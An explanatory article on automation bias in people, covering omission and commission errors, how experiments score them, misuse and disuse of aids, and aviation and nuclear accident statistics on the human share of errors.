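# Automation bias: omission and commission errors, and their origins in aviation and nuclear control rooms

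## What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error, which psychologists call omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to something the aid did not report. For example, a driver misses a motorway exit, despite a sign in plain view, because the satellite navigation aid gave no instruction to leave. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A driver makes this error by turning the wrong way into a one-way street because the aid gave an instruction to turn, although there is a no-entry sign at the corner.

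Both drivers' errors count as automation bias partly because they could have avoided them by looking through the windscreen. A driver in fog so thick that the aid's screen is the only guide may take the same wrong turn, but has nothing to check the aid against, so the fault lies with the aid alone.

The psychologists who introduced the term in the 1990s defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". A cue is any signal an aid gives, such as a warning light or a line of text, and a heuristic is a quick rule that usually gives a good enough answer. Pilots use a warning as a replacement in this sense if they read it and never look at the engine gauges. The aid's designers intended them to read the warning and then check the gauges.

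The shortcut usually works, which is presumably a large part of why people take it. In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka pointed out that automated aids are generally accurate, and that they help aircraft fly safely and power plants run more efficiently. She worried about people relying on them indiscriminately. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for automation largely to reduce human error, and she argued that it may also create new types of human error. For example, a person can follow a wrong instruction from a machine only if the machine gives instructions.

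### From controlling to supervising

Early pilots flew by hand and by eye. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes airmail pilots who followed railway tracks across country, in planes with one landing light slanted downwards so that they could see the rails at night. The aircraft were unstable and needed constant correction. Autopilots took over some of that work (Wiley Post had one for his flight around the world in 1933), and instruments such as the artificial horizon let pilots keep the wings level when cloud hid the ground. With each new device, pilots spent more time watching the instrument panel and less time looking out of the window.

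The largest step came with the generation of airliners that included the Boeing 757 and 767. These had the first glass cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. They also had a flight management computer, which takes a route entered by the crew, works out a fuel-efficient path, navigates along it and can fly most of the journey through the autopilot. Another system, the engine-indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS), displays engine data and reports faults in on-screen messages. On older flight decks, the crew had to find engine faults by scanning the dials.

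In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on how to design such systems, Billings (1991) credits automation with making it feasible for a crew of two instead of three to operate complex airliners safely. The smaller crew saved money but left one fewer person to notice what the automation missed. Billings saw no evidence that the change had made flying less safe.

The job changed for the two who remained. In *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, another NASA paper, Rudisill describes a shift from "direct controller" to "system monitor and supervisor". A supervisor sets the automation's task, monitors it, and steps in when something goes wrong. Some pilots told researchers that they disliked this role. They were still responsible for the flight, but they had given control to a powerful system that offered little feedback, and they found it easy to become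 spectators. Automation reduced the workload during cruise, when it was already low, but often increased it on approach, when a late change of runway could mean reprogramming the computer while also preparing to land.

Automation also changed how pilots check their situation. They can judge height from the look of a runway by trained intuition, but Mosier argues that checking a glass cockpit takes deliberate analysis, because pilots have to work out whether the numbers, modes and settings on several screens agree with each other and with what should be happening. This is slower, and a simple-looking display can hide a complicated system state. One of her examples is the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the system was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Researchers call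 this a mode error. It is better described as related to automation bias than as a case of it, because the automation carried out its setting and the crew misunderstood what that setting was. Still, checking the mode against the rate of descent would have exposed the mistake.

Reactor operators learn the state of the core from alarms, gauges and computer displays, so their work has always been less direct than flying, where pilots could look out of a window. Skitka counted nuclear plants among the workplaces that were becoming steadily more automated. As automatic systems take over adjustments that operators once made by hand, operators, like pilots, spend more of each shift watching. In both jobs, people can correct only what they notice, and much of the information available to them comes from the automation.

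### Aids that inform, recommend or act

Automated systems differ in how much they leave to the person. An engine display provides information, such as a temperature or a fault, and the crew works out what to do. A navigation aid recommends actions to the driver, such as turning left. An autopilot acts, and the pilot either lets it continue or disconnects it.

The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alert when an aircraft is flying too close to terrain, shows where one of these boundaries falls. It warns the crew of a danger they may be unable to see, but the pilots have to pull the aircraft up themselves. It is also effective. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground declined sharply after the system was introduced in 1975.

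Strictly, an automated aid is a system that monitors, warns, diagnoses or recommends while a person still makes the decisions. An autopilot in full control is not an aid in this sense, but the displays that report on it are. The errors people can make depend on what the aid does. If it only reports faults, the obvious danger is that people stop looking for faults themselves and miss the ones it fails to report. If it also recommends a response, people can follow a bad recommendation as well.

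Real equipment does not always fit into one category. A car's navigation aid displays a map, which is information, and gives spoken directions, which are recommendations. A system that acts can also hide information. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine during automated flight. The automation compensated until it reached the limits of its control, and the aircraft then went into a dive from which the pilot eventually recovered. According to Rudisill, the automation had masked the approaching loss of control from the crew.

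Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, make a finer division than informing, recommending and acting. Their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted such a model partly because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so automating one stage also changes the work left for people.

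### Reliability, verification and complacency

Reliability is the proportion of cases in which an aid's output is correct. An aid can fail to report a fault that exists, or it can give a directive that does not fit the situation. It might make one of these errors rarely and the other often, so a single reliability figure can mislead, and it helps to know which cases it includes.

Verification means checking the aid's output against an independent source, such as a gauge. The source must be independent because if a warning message and a dial both take their reading from the same broken sensor, they will match but both be wrong.

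Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 faults occur across a fleet of aircraft. Crews without an automated aid notice 90 per cent of them and miss 100, while the aid reports 98 per cent and misses 20. If crews with the aid keep looking as carefully as before, and the faults it misses are no harder for a person to spot than the rest, they catch 18 of those 20 and only two get through. If they stop looking, all 20 get through. That is still far fewer than 100, so the aid improves safety either way, but crews who stop looking miss ten times as many faults as they would if they kept checking. They are unlikely to notice the difference, because nothing goes wrong on most flights.

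Something like this seems to have happened with real equipment. Manufacturers installed altitude alerts and takeoff configuration warnings as a backup, to catch the occasional item that a crew had overlooked. The configuration is the position of the flaps and other movable surfaces, which must be right for a safe takeoff. Billings reports that after long periods of dependable service, such devices had in practice become the primary alert. He cites accidents to a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta Boeing 727 at Dallas. In each, the crew apparently did not check the configuration as procedure required, and the warning system gave no warning. Billings writes only that the presence of usually reliable automation "may have affected" the pilots. An investigation probably couldn't establish more than that, since crews also skipped checklist items before such warnings existed.

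Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. It overlaps with automation bias, especially in omission errors, and some researchers would prefer to treat the two as one phenomenon. They differ mostly in emphasis. Complacency concerns how closely a person watches the system, while automation bias concerns what information the person uses to decide. A pilot who glances at every gauge, sees that they contradict a warning and obeys the warning anyway has made a commission error without being complacent in this sense.

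### Misuse and disuse

In a 1997 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (neglect or underuse). They argued that misuse can result in failures of monitoring or in decision biases. Automation bias and complacency both fall under misuse.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In their example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected the automated controllers their employers had installed, which undermined any benefit the controllers could have brought. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research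 Laboratory, describe research in which people often underused automated aids and often relied on them too much.

Disuse often has a sensible origin, even when it looks like stubbornness. Parasuraman and Riley trace it mainly to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who forget how rarely the fault occurs. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a real fault, and an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of real faults and 1 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only about one alarm in eleven is genuine, although the device is right 99 per cent of the time. An operator who has responded to ten false alarms may well ignore the next alarm.

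The designer can make the alarm less sensitive so that it sounds falsely less often, but it will then miss more real faults, and an operator who trusts it will miss them too. A change that corrects disuse can therefore allow more omission errors.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly responsible when operators rely too much on automation.

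"Overreliance" implies that there is a right amount of reliance, but the outcome of a single case cannot establish what it is. A driver who follows a good navigation aid down an unfamiliar road and meets an unmarked closure has been unlucky. Whether someone relied too much depends on what other information was available, how much time and effort it would have taken to check, and how bad the consequences of an error would be. Cross-checking a flight computer during a busy approach takes much more time and effort than glancing at a no-entry sign, but the stakes are also far higher.

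### A bias in people

Automation bias concerns human judgment. In news about AI, "bias" can instead mean prejudice inside an algorithm, such as a hiring program that scores women lower than equally qualified men. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a person can rely too heavily on a program that treats everyone fairly. But the two are worse together, because an unfair recommendation is more likely to do harm when nobody examines it.

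NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes three kinds of bias in its 2022 classification of bias in AI. Systemic bias comes from institutions, statistical and computational bias comes from data and algorithms, and human bias includes automation complacency. The terminology is not settled, however. The NIST glossary defines "human reporting bias" as people relying on automation instead of seeking information themselves, which is very close to the original definition of automation bias.

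The EU's AI Act also uses the term. *Article 14* requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that it is much older than current AI and well documented in aviation. They consider the Act's definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. One simplification is that the article refers to reliance on the output a system produces, whereas in an omission error the system produced no warning.

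## How do omission errors differ from commission errors?

Omission and commission errors follow from different failures by the automated aid. Under the definitions that Skitka and Mosier used, an omission error follows when the aid fails to detect a problem, and a commission error follows when it gives a wrong directive or warning.

Despite their names, omission and commission errors are not defined by whether a person acts. Someone can make an omission error by doing something, or a commission error by doing nothing. In most of the early experiments, though, omission errors were failures to act and commission errors were actions, as with the drivers who missed an exit and turned the wrong way into a one-way street.

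### When each error is possible

Which error a person can make depends on whether a problem exists and on what the aid outputs.

| Aid's output | A problem exists | No problem exists |
|---|---|---|
| No report of a problem | Omission error possible | Aid is right |
| A report or directive that fits the situation | Aid is right | Aid is right |
| A report or directive that does not fit the situation | Commission error possible | Commission error possible |

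The errors are only "possible" in these cells because a person with another source of information may still catch the aid's mistake.

People can also make mistakes when the aid is correct. A pilot who ignores a correct fire warning has made a serious one, but it is disuse of the aid, not automation bias.

### How experimenters score the errors

Good aids rarely fail, so researchers plant failures to collect enough data. Skitka's experiments with students used W/PANES, a simplified NASA flight simulation. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press a particular button. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do.

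One of these experiments had 100 events over eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could find the right answer whenever the aid disagreed with the gauges or map.

Skitka's team scored an omission error only if a student made no response to an event that the aid had failed to announce. A student who saw a gauge in the red zone and pressed the wrong button had not made an omission error, because pressing any button showed awareness of the event. This rule is a reasonable way to measure noticing, but it is lenient by cockpit standards, because a pilot who notices a fault and responds wrongly has still not corrected it.

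For commission errors, the team checked whether the student's response matched the false directive. If the aid told a student to reset a gauge that was reading normally, pressing the button counted as a commission error, whether or not the student had looked at the gauge first. The score therefore can't separate students who never checked from those who checked and obeyed the aid anyway, so researchers studied that question in other experiments. Inattentive students could also score well, since a student who ignored both the aid and the gauges would get a perfect score on any false directive where the right response was to do nothing.

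Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, scored the errors by their results. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine hypothetical patients, using simulated prescribing software. Each patient's list included one unsafe order, such as a drug that interacted badly with another or an excessive dose. In three of the nine scenarios, the software gave no alert about the unsafe order and a false alert about a safe drug. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference work, and they knew to trust it over an alert.

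A student made an omission error by failing to detect the unsafe order. Correcting the order, for example by lowering a harmful dose to a safe one, counted as detection. This rule is stricter than the W/PANES rule for omission errors, because a student who felt uneasy about an order but submitted it unchanged still made an error. A student made a commission error by leaving out a safe drug because of the false alert.

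### Comparing people with and without an aid

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because an aid did not report it. People also miss problems when they have no aid, so measuring omission errors requires a comparison between people with and without one. Skitka gave one group of students an aid and another group none, then counted how many of the same events each group missed. Both groups could face the same events because a gauge can enter its red zone whether or not an aid is there to report it.

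Commission errors can't be compared between people with and without an aid, because people without one have no false directive to follow. Skitka called these errors "only logically possible" with an aid, and she reported their rate without comparing it to anything.

Lyell and colleagues partly solved this problem. People can leave out a safe drug even without a false alert, and the researchers measured how often that happened. Students without alerts left out the safe drug in 7.4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 64.3 per cent when they received a false alert about it. A similar baseline for W/PANES would be the number of times unaided students pressed a button for a gauge that was reading normally. That number was presumably small, so including it probably wouldn't have changed the comparison much.

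In the prescribing experiment, the baseline mattered far more for omission errors than for commission errors. Students missed the unsafe order in 77.8 per cent of scenarios when the software failed to flag it, but also in 49.1 per cent of scenarios when they had no alerts. If the two sets of scenarios were otherwise alike, nearly two thirds of the omission errors made with the faulty software would have happened anyway, compared with about one in nine of the commission errors. Reporting only the 77.8 per cent would greatly exaggerate the effect of the software. This is less of a problem with W/PANES, because students without an aid missed very few of the events.

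### Hard cases

A commission error can occur even when the fault is real, if the automation misdiagnoses it. In one of Skitka's written scenarios, a pilot hears a bang, smells smoke and finds the aircraft hard to handle. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. If the gauges are right, a pilot who turns off engine 1 makes a commission error.

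It seems better to count that pilot's decision once, as a commission error. The pilot also did nothing about engine 2, which the aid did not report, so there is some case for counting an omission error as well. But the pilot knew something was wrong and responded, and under the W/PANES rule any response rules out an omission error.

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. The marks are only meant to draw attention to an area, and the clinician judges whether it might be cancer. Suppose the software marks a harmless patch but not a tumour elsewhere on the image. A clinician who examines the patch, correctly dismisses it and looks no further has made an omission error by missing the tumour.

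Another clinician might mistake the patch for cancer because of the mark and call the patient back for more tests. That is a commission error about the patch, but the patient does have cancer and gets the tests she needs. A researcher who scores each area of the image would record an error, while one who scores each patient would record a correct decision.

In another of Skitka's scenarios, the gauges in a nuclear plant indicate that coolant flow has failed and the core is overheating, but the computer has not sounded an alarm. When the shift supervisor asks it to check again, it displays a message that all systems are fine. If the gauges are right and the supervisor leaves the reactor running, this looks like an omission error, because the computer failed to report a problem.

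Skitka's team treated the message differently. The researchers checked that participants understood whether the computer was recommending for or against an emergency shutdown before they made any choices. If "all systems are fine" is a recommendation against shutting down, then following it is a commission error. Both readings are defensible, but an "all normal" message often carries no more information than the absence of an alarm, as with a green light that stays on until a red one replaces it. It is simpler to call accepting such a message an omission error, and to keep "commission error" for cases where the aid reports a specific problem or gives an instruction.

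If the computer instead displayed "do not shut down the reactor", a supervisor who obeyed would be making a commission error by following a wrong directive. The supervisor leaves the controls alone in both versions, and the difference is in what the computer displayed.

Skitka had a reason to write scenarios in which the computer recommended inaction. The directives in W/PANES always told students to do something, while the gauges generally indicated that they should do nothing or do something else. A high count of commission errors could therefore have reflected a general preference for action rather than a preference for the aid's advice.

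In the prescribing experiment, the usual link between error and action runs backwards. The omission error was to prescribe something harmful, which is an action. The commission error left the patient without a drug that they needed. (The student did have to click a button to remove the order, but the mistake lay in what the patient did not receive.)

In some tasks, every option is an action. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an automated aid recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants followed its advice on 75 per cent of the trials where it was correct and 57 per cent of the trials where it recommended the worse manoeuvre. Following the worse recommendation is a commission error, although the participant had to turn one way or the other.

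### Misses, false alarms, reliance and compliance

In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well a person or device detects a signal, a miss is a failure to report a signal that is present, and a false alarm is a report of one that is absent.

Alberdi and colleagues apply the distinction, using the terms "false negative" and "false positive", both to the tool alone and to the tool and its user together. If the tool misses a tumour and the clinician finds it, the tool has produced a false negative but the pair has not. If the clinician also misses it because the software did not mark it, the clinician has made an omission error and the pair has produced a false negative. A false positive from the tool likewise becomes a false positive from the pair if the user makes a commission error. The pilot's wrong diagnosis doesn't fit either term neatly, because shutting down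 engine 1 responds to a false alarm about that engine and misses a fault in the other.

The two categories may also fail to cover errors made after the tool has reported a problem. When the prescribing software gave correct alerts, students overrode them and submitted the unsafe order in 8.3 per cent of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues count these as omission errors too, but Skitka's definition excludes them because the software did report the problem.

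Alberdi and colleagues describe a subtler way that a tool can contribute to a miss. When it produces many false alarms, the user spends time and attention examining and explaining the marks, and may not finish searching the rest of the image. This user did not rely on the tool too much and may even have distrusted it, but an experimenter who counted only missed targets could easily mistake the miss for automation bias.

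Later research on alarms often uses the terms "reliance" and "compliance", which Alberdi and colleagues take from Meyer. Compliance means responding to a warning as it directs, and reliance means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. Alberdi and colleagues connect these terms to Skitka's by linking undue compliance to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. "Reliance" is narrower here than in "overreliance", which usually covers both behaviors.

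The terms apply whether the aid is right or wrong, so a researcher can measure how often people comply with warnings in general. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* favours them because they describe observable behaviour without assuming what caused it, such as trust or complacency. However, they leave out part of what Skitka and Mosier wanted to capture. Someone who obeys a correct warning has complied with it, whether they checked every gauge first or obeyed without looking.

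Measuring compliance separately is also useful because people can lose confidence specifically in an aid's warnings. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), some warnings sounded when there was no hazard, and participants ignored the warnings even in the condition where they were more reliable. Drivers who ignore warnings will make few commission errors, but they also lose the benefit of the correct warnings. The evidence is mixed, however, as some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally often whatever the rate of false alarms.

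Definitions have also changed over time. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire measuring people's tendency towards complacency, describes an omission error as a "failure to act on an accurate signal". This is compatible with Skitka's definition if the signal is a gauge reading. But if the signal is a warning from the aid, the phrase means ignoring a correct alert, which is close to the opposite of what she meant.

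### Older and unrelated meanings

Engineers used the terms "omission" and "commission" long before psychologists applied them to automation. The standard reference for nuclear plants is Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann completed in 1983. It gives methods and estimated probabilities for predicting how often plant staff will make mistakes that affect safety equipment. Analysts in this tradition compare what a person did with what the task required. An error of omission is a skipped task or step. An error of commission is a task or step performed incorrectly, an unnecessary act, or a step done out of order, too early or too late.

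Automation plays no part in these definitions. An operator who forgets to open a valve has made an error of omission even if the plant has no computer. The two vocabularies agree on some cases and conflict on others:

| Case | Automation bias research | Nuclear reliability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot does not respond to an engine fault that the aid failed to report | Omission | Omission |
| A pilot turns off the healthy engine on the aid's advice | Commission | Commission |
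| A student prescribes a harmful drug after the software gives no alert | Omission | Commission |
| A supervisor leaves an overheating reactor running because the aid directs it | Commission | Omission |
| An operator turns the wrong switch because two labels look alike | Neither | Commission |

The older meaning was also current in aviation while Skitka and Mosier were doing their research. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, used it to classify incident reports from a US aviation safety database. She expected omissions to be harder for pilots to notice than wrong actions, because pilots tend to watch for the effects of what they do, and an omitted action has no effect to watch for. In the reports, most omissions were noticed incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. A count of "omission errors"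 in an aviation or nuclear report from this period may therefore use the older meaning and include many errors that had nothing to do with an automated aid.

"Omission bias" is a separate concept from moral psychology. It is the tendency to judge causing harm by acting as worse than letting the same harm happen. In one experiment, participants read about a tennis player who knows that the next day's opponent is allergic to a certain food. Most thought it was worse for the player to recommend the food than to keep quiet while the opponent ordered it.

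Omission bias affects how people evaluate a choice, whereas a person who makes an omission error has often not noticed that there is a choice to make. Omission bias could still influence how people use automation. For example, a supervisor might disregard a correct shutdown alarm because they would feel at fault for a needless shutdown but not for a reactor accident. That would be disuse of the alarm, not an omission or commission error in Skitka's sense.

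## Why did the human share of errors rise as errors became rarer?

By the 1990s, safety researchers commonly wrote that human error played a part in 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives that range and states that accidents with a purely mechanical cause had fallen markedly over 40 years, while those with at least some human cause had fallen much more slowly. If so, the share of accidents attributed to people must have risen as flying became safer.

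The human share of errors can rise even while people improve, so a rising share doesn't mean that people were getting worse, whether because automation had made them careless or for some other reason. It is also unclear how widely the share rose. It seems to have risen in the US Navy, but the flight crew's share of airline accidents fell after the 1980s.

### The arithmetic

The human share of accidents is the number caused by people divided by the total, so it rises whenever accidents caused by people fall by a smaller proportion than accidents with other causes.

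Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents a year, 40 caused by human error and 60 by mechanical failure. Better training then halves the human accidents to 20, and better engineering cuts the mechanical ones to 6, while the number of flights stays the same. The total falls to 26, but the human share rises from 40 per cent to 77 per cent because mechanical accidents fell by more.

Now suppose that automation also introduces 4 accidents of a new kind, in which crews misunderstand it or trust it too much. People then cause 24 accidents out of 30, or 80 per cent. The new accidents matter, but they add only three percentage points to the share. The rest of the rise happened because mechanical accidents fell so steeply. Someone who knew only that the share had doubled from 40 to 80 per cent couldn't tell whether any accidents were related to automation.

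The human share can also fall without any improvement in human performance. If mechanical accidents had doubled to 120 while human accidents stayed at 40, the human share would have dropped to 25 per cent. Finding out what changed requires the rate of each kind of accident, per flight or per flight hour, and a consistent rule for classifying accidents.

### Military aviation

The clearest support for a rising share comes from Shappell and Wiegmann's *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92*. They found that mishaps attributed to human error and those attributed to mechanical or environmental factors both declined steadily over the 16 years, but that human-error mishaps declined much more slowly, as in the invented example. The FAA report cites this study for its statement about 40 years of aviation, but 16 years of data from one military service are limited support for such a broad statement.

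Over a longer period, however, the navy's losses from pilot error may have fallen about as fast as its other losses. Alkov (1987), in *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation*, reported that the navy had lost almost 18 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours 33 years earlier, and that the rate had since fallen to 3.5. Pilot error usually accounted for slightly less than half of the causes, although its share had recently increased. If that share was close to half at both dates, losses from pilot error fell from roughly nine to about two per 100,000 hours because pilots, or the aircraft and training that supported them, had improved.

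*Orientation and disorientation in aviation* describes a survey of UK military accidents that compared 1983–1992 with 1993–2002. The overall accident rate fell, especially for helicopters, but the rate of accidents related to spatial disorientation, in which pilots misjudge the aircraft's position or motion, hardly changed. This kind of human failure therefore seems to have made up a larger share of accidents in the second decade.

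### Airlines

The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) wrote that well-engineered jets had reduced mechanical accidents, and that the pilots' share of accidents had grown as a result. This may well be true of the change from propeller aircraft to jets, but during the jet era the share moved little at first. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) later put the flight crew's share at a fairly constant 70 to 77 per cent over 30 years. Accidents became less frequent over the same period, so those caused by crews must have declined about as fast as the rest.

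The figures come from Boeing's worldwide count of hull losses, which are accidents that destroy a jet or damage it beyond economic repair. Boeing gives each accident one primary cause, as determined by the investigating authority, and calculates shares from the accidents with known causes. Orlady's *Today's Professional Airline Pilot* (1990) reproduces the figures for 1978–1987, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001, 2005) gives later ones.

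| Hull losses worldwide | 1978–1987 | 1991–2000 | 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known primary cause | 117 | 146 | 133 |
| Flight crew | 82 (70%) | 96 (66%) | 75 (56%) |
| Aeroplane | 15 (13%) | 19 (13%) | 23 (17%) |
| Cause unknown or report awaited | 27 | 65 | 44 |

The share attributed to the flight crew fell, and the share attributed to the aeroplane rose slightly. Boeing also gives the number of departures for the two later periods, which overlap by six years. Dividing hull losses by departures shows that losses attributed to crews fell from 0.60 to 0.44 per million departures, while those attributed to the aeroplane rose from 0.12 to 0.14. The second change is too small to mean much, but together the two changes are the opposite of what the FAA report describes.

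Crews were probably the primary cause of a smaller share of losses in 1995–2004 than in 1991–2000, but the accidents with unknown causes leave some doubt because the possible ranges overlap. If crews were the primary cause of none of the unexplained losses, their share of all losses was 45 per cent in 1991–2000 and 42 per cent in 1995–2004. If they were the primary cause of every one, their share was 76 per cent in the earlier period and 67 per cent in the later one.

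*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) provides stronger evidence against a rising human share. It draws on National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports on 558 US airline accidents between 1983 and 2002. One experienced commercial pilot coded every report, so a change of coder can't explain the trend. The table gives accidents per 10 million flights.

| US airline accidents | 1983–87 | 1988–92 | 1993–97 | 1998–2002 |
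|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot error involved | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| No pilot error involved | 19.8 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| All accidents | 34.0 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Share involving pilot error | 42% | 36% | 31% | 25% |

The pilots' share of accidents fell mainly because the rate of accidents involving pilot error fell by 40 per cent. The rate of other accidents also rose, which lowered the share further. If that rate had not changed, the share would still have fallen to 30 per cent.

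Much of the improvement was in decision-making. Accidents involving poor decisions fell by 71 per cent, and those involving poor crew interaction by 68 per cent. Baker and colleagues think this was partly due to technology, such as displays that help pilots avoid dangerous weather and know exactly where they are. They also credit training in how crews work together.

This study is an imperfect test of what happens when accidents become rarer, because the overall accident rate barely changed. But the accidents did become less deadly. The proportion that killed the captain fell from 11.8 to 1.6 per cent, partly because more of them happened on the ground. The rate of accidents to stationary aircraft rose from 2.5 to 6.0 per 10 million flights, and the rate during pushback from the gate rose from zero to 3.1.

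These ground accidents also show why the pilots' share differs from the human share. They include service vehicles hitting aircraft and jet blast hitting ramp workers, and Baker and colleagues suggest that errors by ground staff and air traffic controllers may have played a growing part. Counting those errors could reduce or even reverse the fall. The study is therefore good evidence that pilot error became a smaller part of the problem, but not that human error in general did.

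### Nuclear plants

The same arithmetic applies to reactors, but the aviation figures don't show that the human share rose there too. Testing that would require the rate of reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) per year of operation and the proportion of trips to which people contributed, judged by the same rule throughout.

Trip counts also mainly measure how often something disturbs the plant, not how often accidents happen, because a trip often means that the protection system has worked as intended. A technician might cause a trip by testing the wrong channel, with no automated advice involved. An operator who misses a developing fault might contribute to an event that never causes a trip.

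Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, draw on experience in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight. They conclude that automation has improved safety overall but has introduced new kinds of failure. Both could be true whether the human share of errors rose or fell.

### Equipment improved faster than people

Where the human share did rise, the simplest explanation is that equipment reliability improved faster than human reliability. This fits the navy's figures for 1977–1992 and does not assume that automation affected people's behaviour.

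However, better equipment, such as the ground proximity warning system, can also prevent accidents that people would otherwise have caused. A chart covering 1971 to 1980, reproduced by Orlady, a retired United Airlines captain, shows 17 crashes into terrain before the system and a similar one for air traffic controllers came into use in the United States, and two afterwards. He points out that a serious crew error had probably preceded most of the warnings, and he saw nothing in the decline to suggest that pilots were behaving any better.

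Accidents attributed to people can become rarer even if people make as many errors as before, because the equipment catches more of those errors. A crew that makes no more errors than before will also have more accidents if the equipment stops catching its errors.

### Automation left people the hardest tasks

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial process control. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operators they did not trust with routine work are therefore left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate.

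Operators also gain two jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to monitoring, because even a motivated person can't watch attentively for rare events for much more than half an hour. Automation also makes taking over harder. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. They must also work out the plant's recent history, perhaps with very little time, because they haven't been controlling it continuously. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

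Operators can fail on a much larger share of the problems they face without getting any worse at solving them. Suppose, as an invented example, that they face 1,000 problems a year and fail on 1 per cent of the 900 easy ones and 10 per cent of the 100 hard ones, which makes 19 failures. If automation then handles all the easy problems perfectly, the same operators fail on 10 per cent of the problems they face instead of 1.9 per cent. If lack of practice raises that to 15 per cent, they have become worse at hard problems, but there are still only 15 failures instead of 19.

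Human failures fall slowly in this example because the hard problems remain. If equipment failures fall faster, the human share rises.

Lee (1989), in *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, applied similar reasoning to airliners. Lee, an official at Australia's air safety investigator, called monitoring a highly reliable flight deck "a classic vigilance task". In one of his examples, a Boeing 747 lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes without the crew noticing, although the instruments showed the problem accurately the whole time.

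Bainbridge's paper makes an argument about how work changes but has no data on accidents over time that could test it. The airline data only partly fit the argument. Baker and colleagues found that accidents involving poor decisions became much rarer, while accidents involving poor physical handling of the aircraft, such as a bad response to a bounced landing, showed no trend. If pilots were getting less practice, we would expect slower progress in manual skills, but if their skills had seriously declined, we might have expected these handling accidents to increase.

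### Automation created new errors

Some accidents could not have happened without automation. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had taken conflicting actions.

*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes an incident off the Florida coast that comes closer to automation bias. The crew of another A300 apparently believed that the autothrottle was holding their speed, but it had disengaged. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below its set speed and stalled. One indicator had changed from green to amber and a button light had gone out, but neither was likely to attract attention. The crew could presumably have noticed the loss of speed by checking the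 airspeed display.

A Boeing 737 crashed on approach to Amsterdam in 2009 after a faulty radar altimeter sent wrong data to its autothrottle, which reduced thrust too far. The crew knew the altimeter had failed. According to Feary and Roth, the crew did not realise that the altimeter's data still affected the autothrottle, and the cockpit display showed the same indication as it would have if the autothrottle had been doing what they expected.

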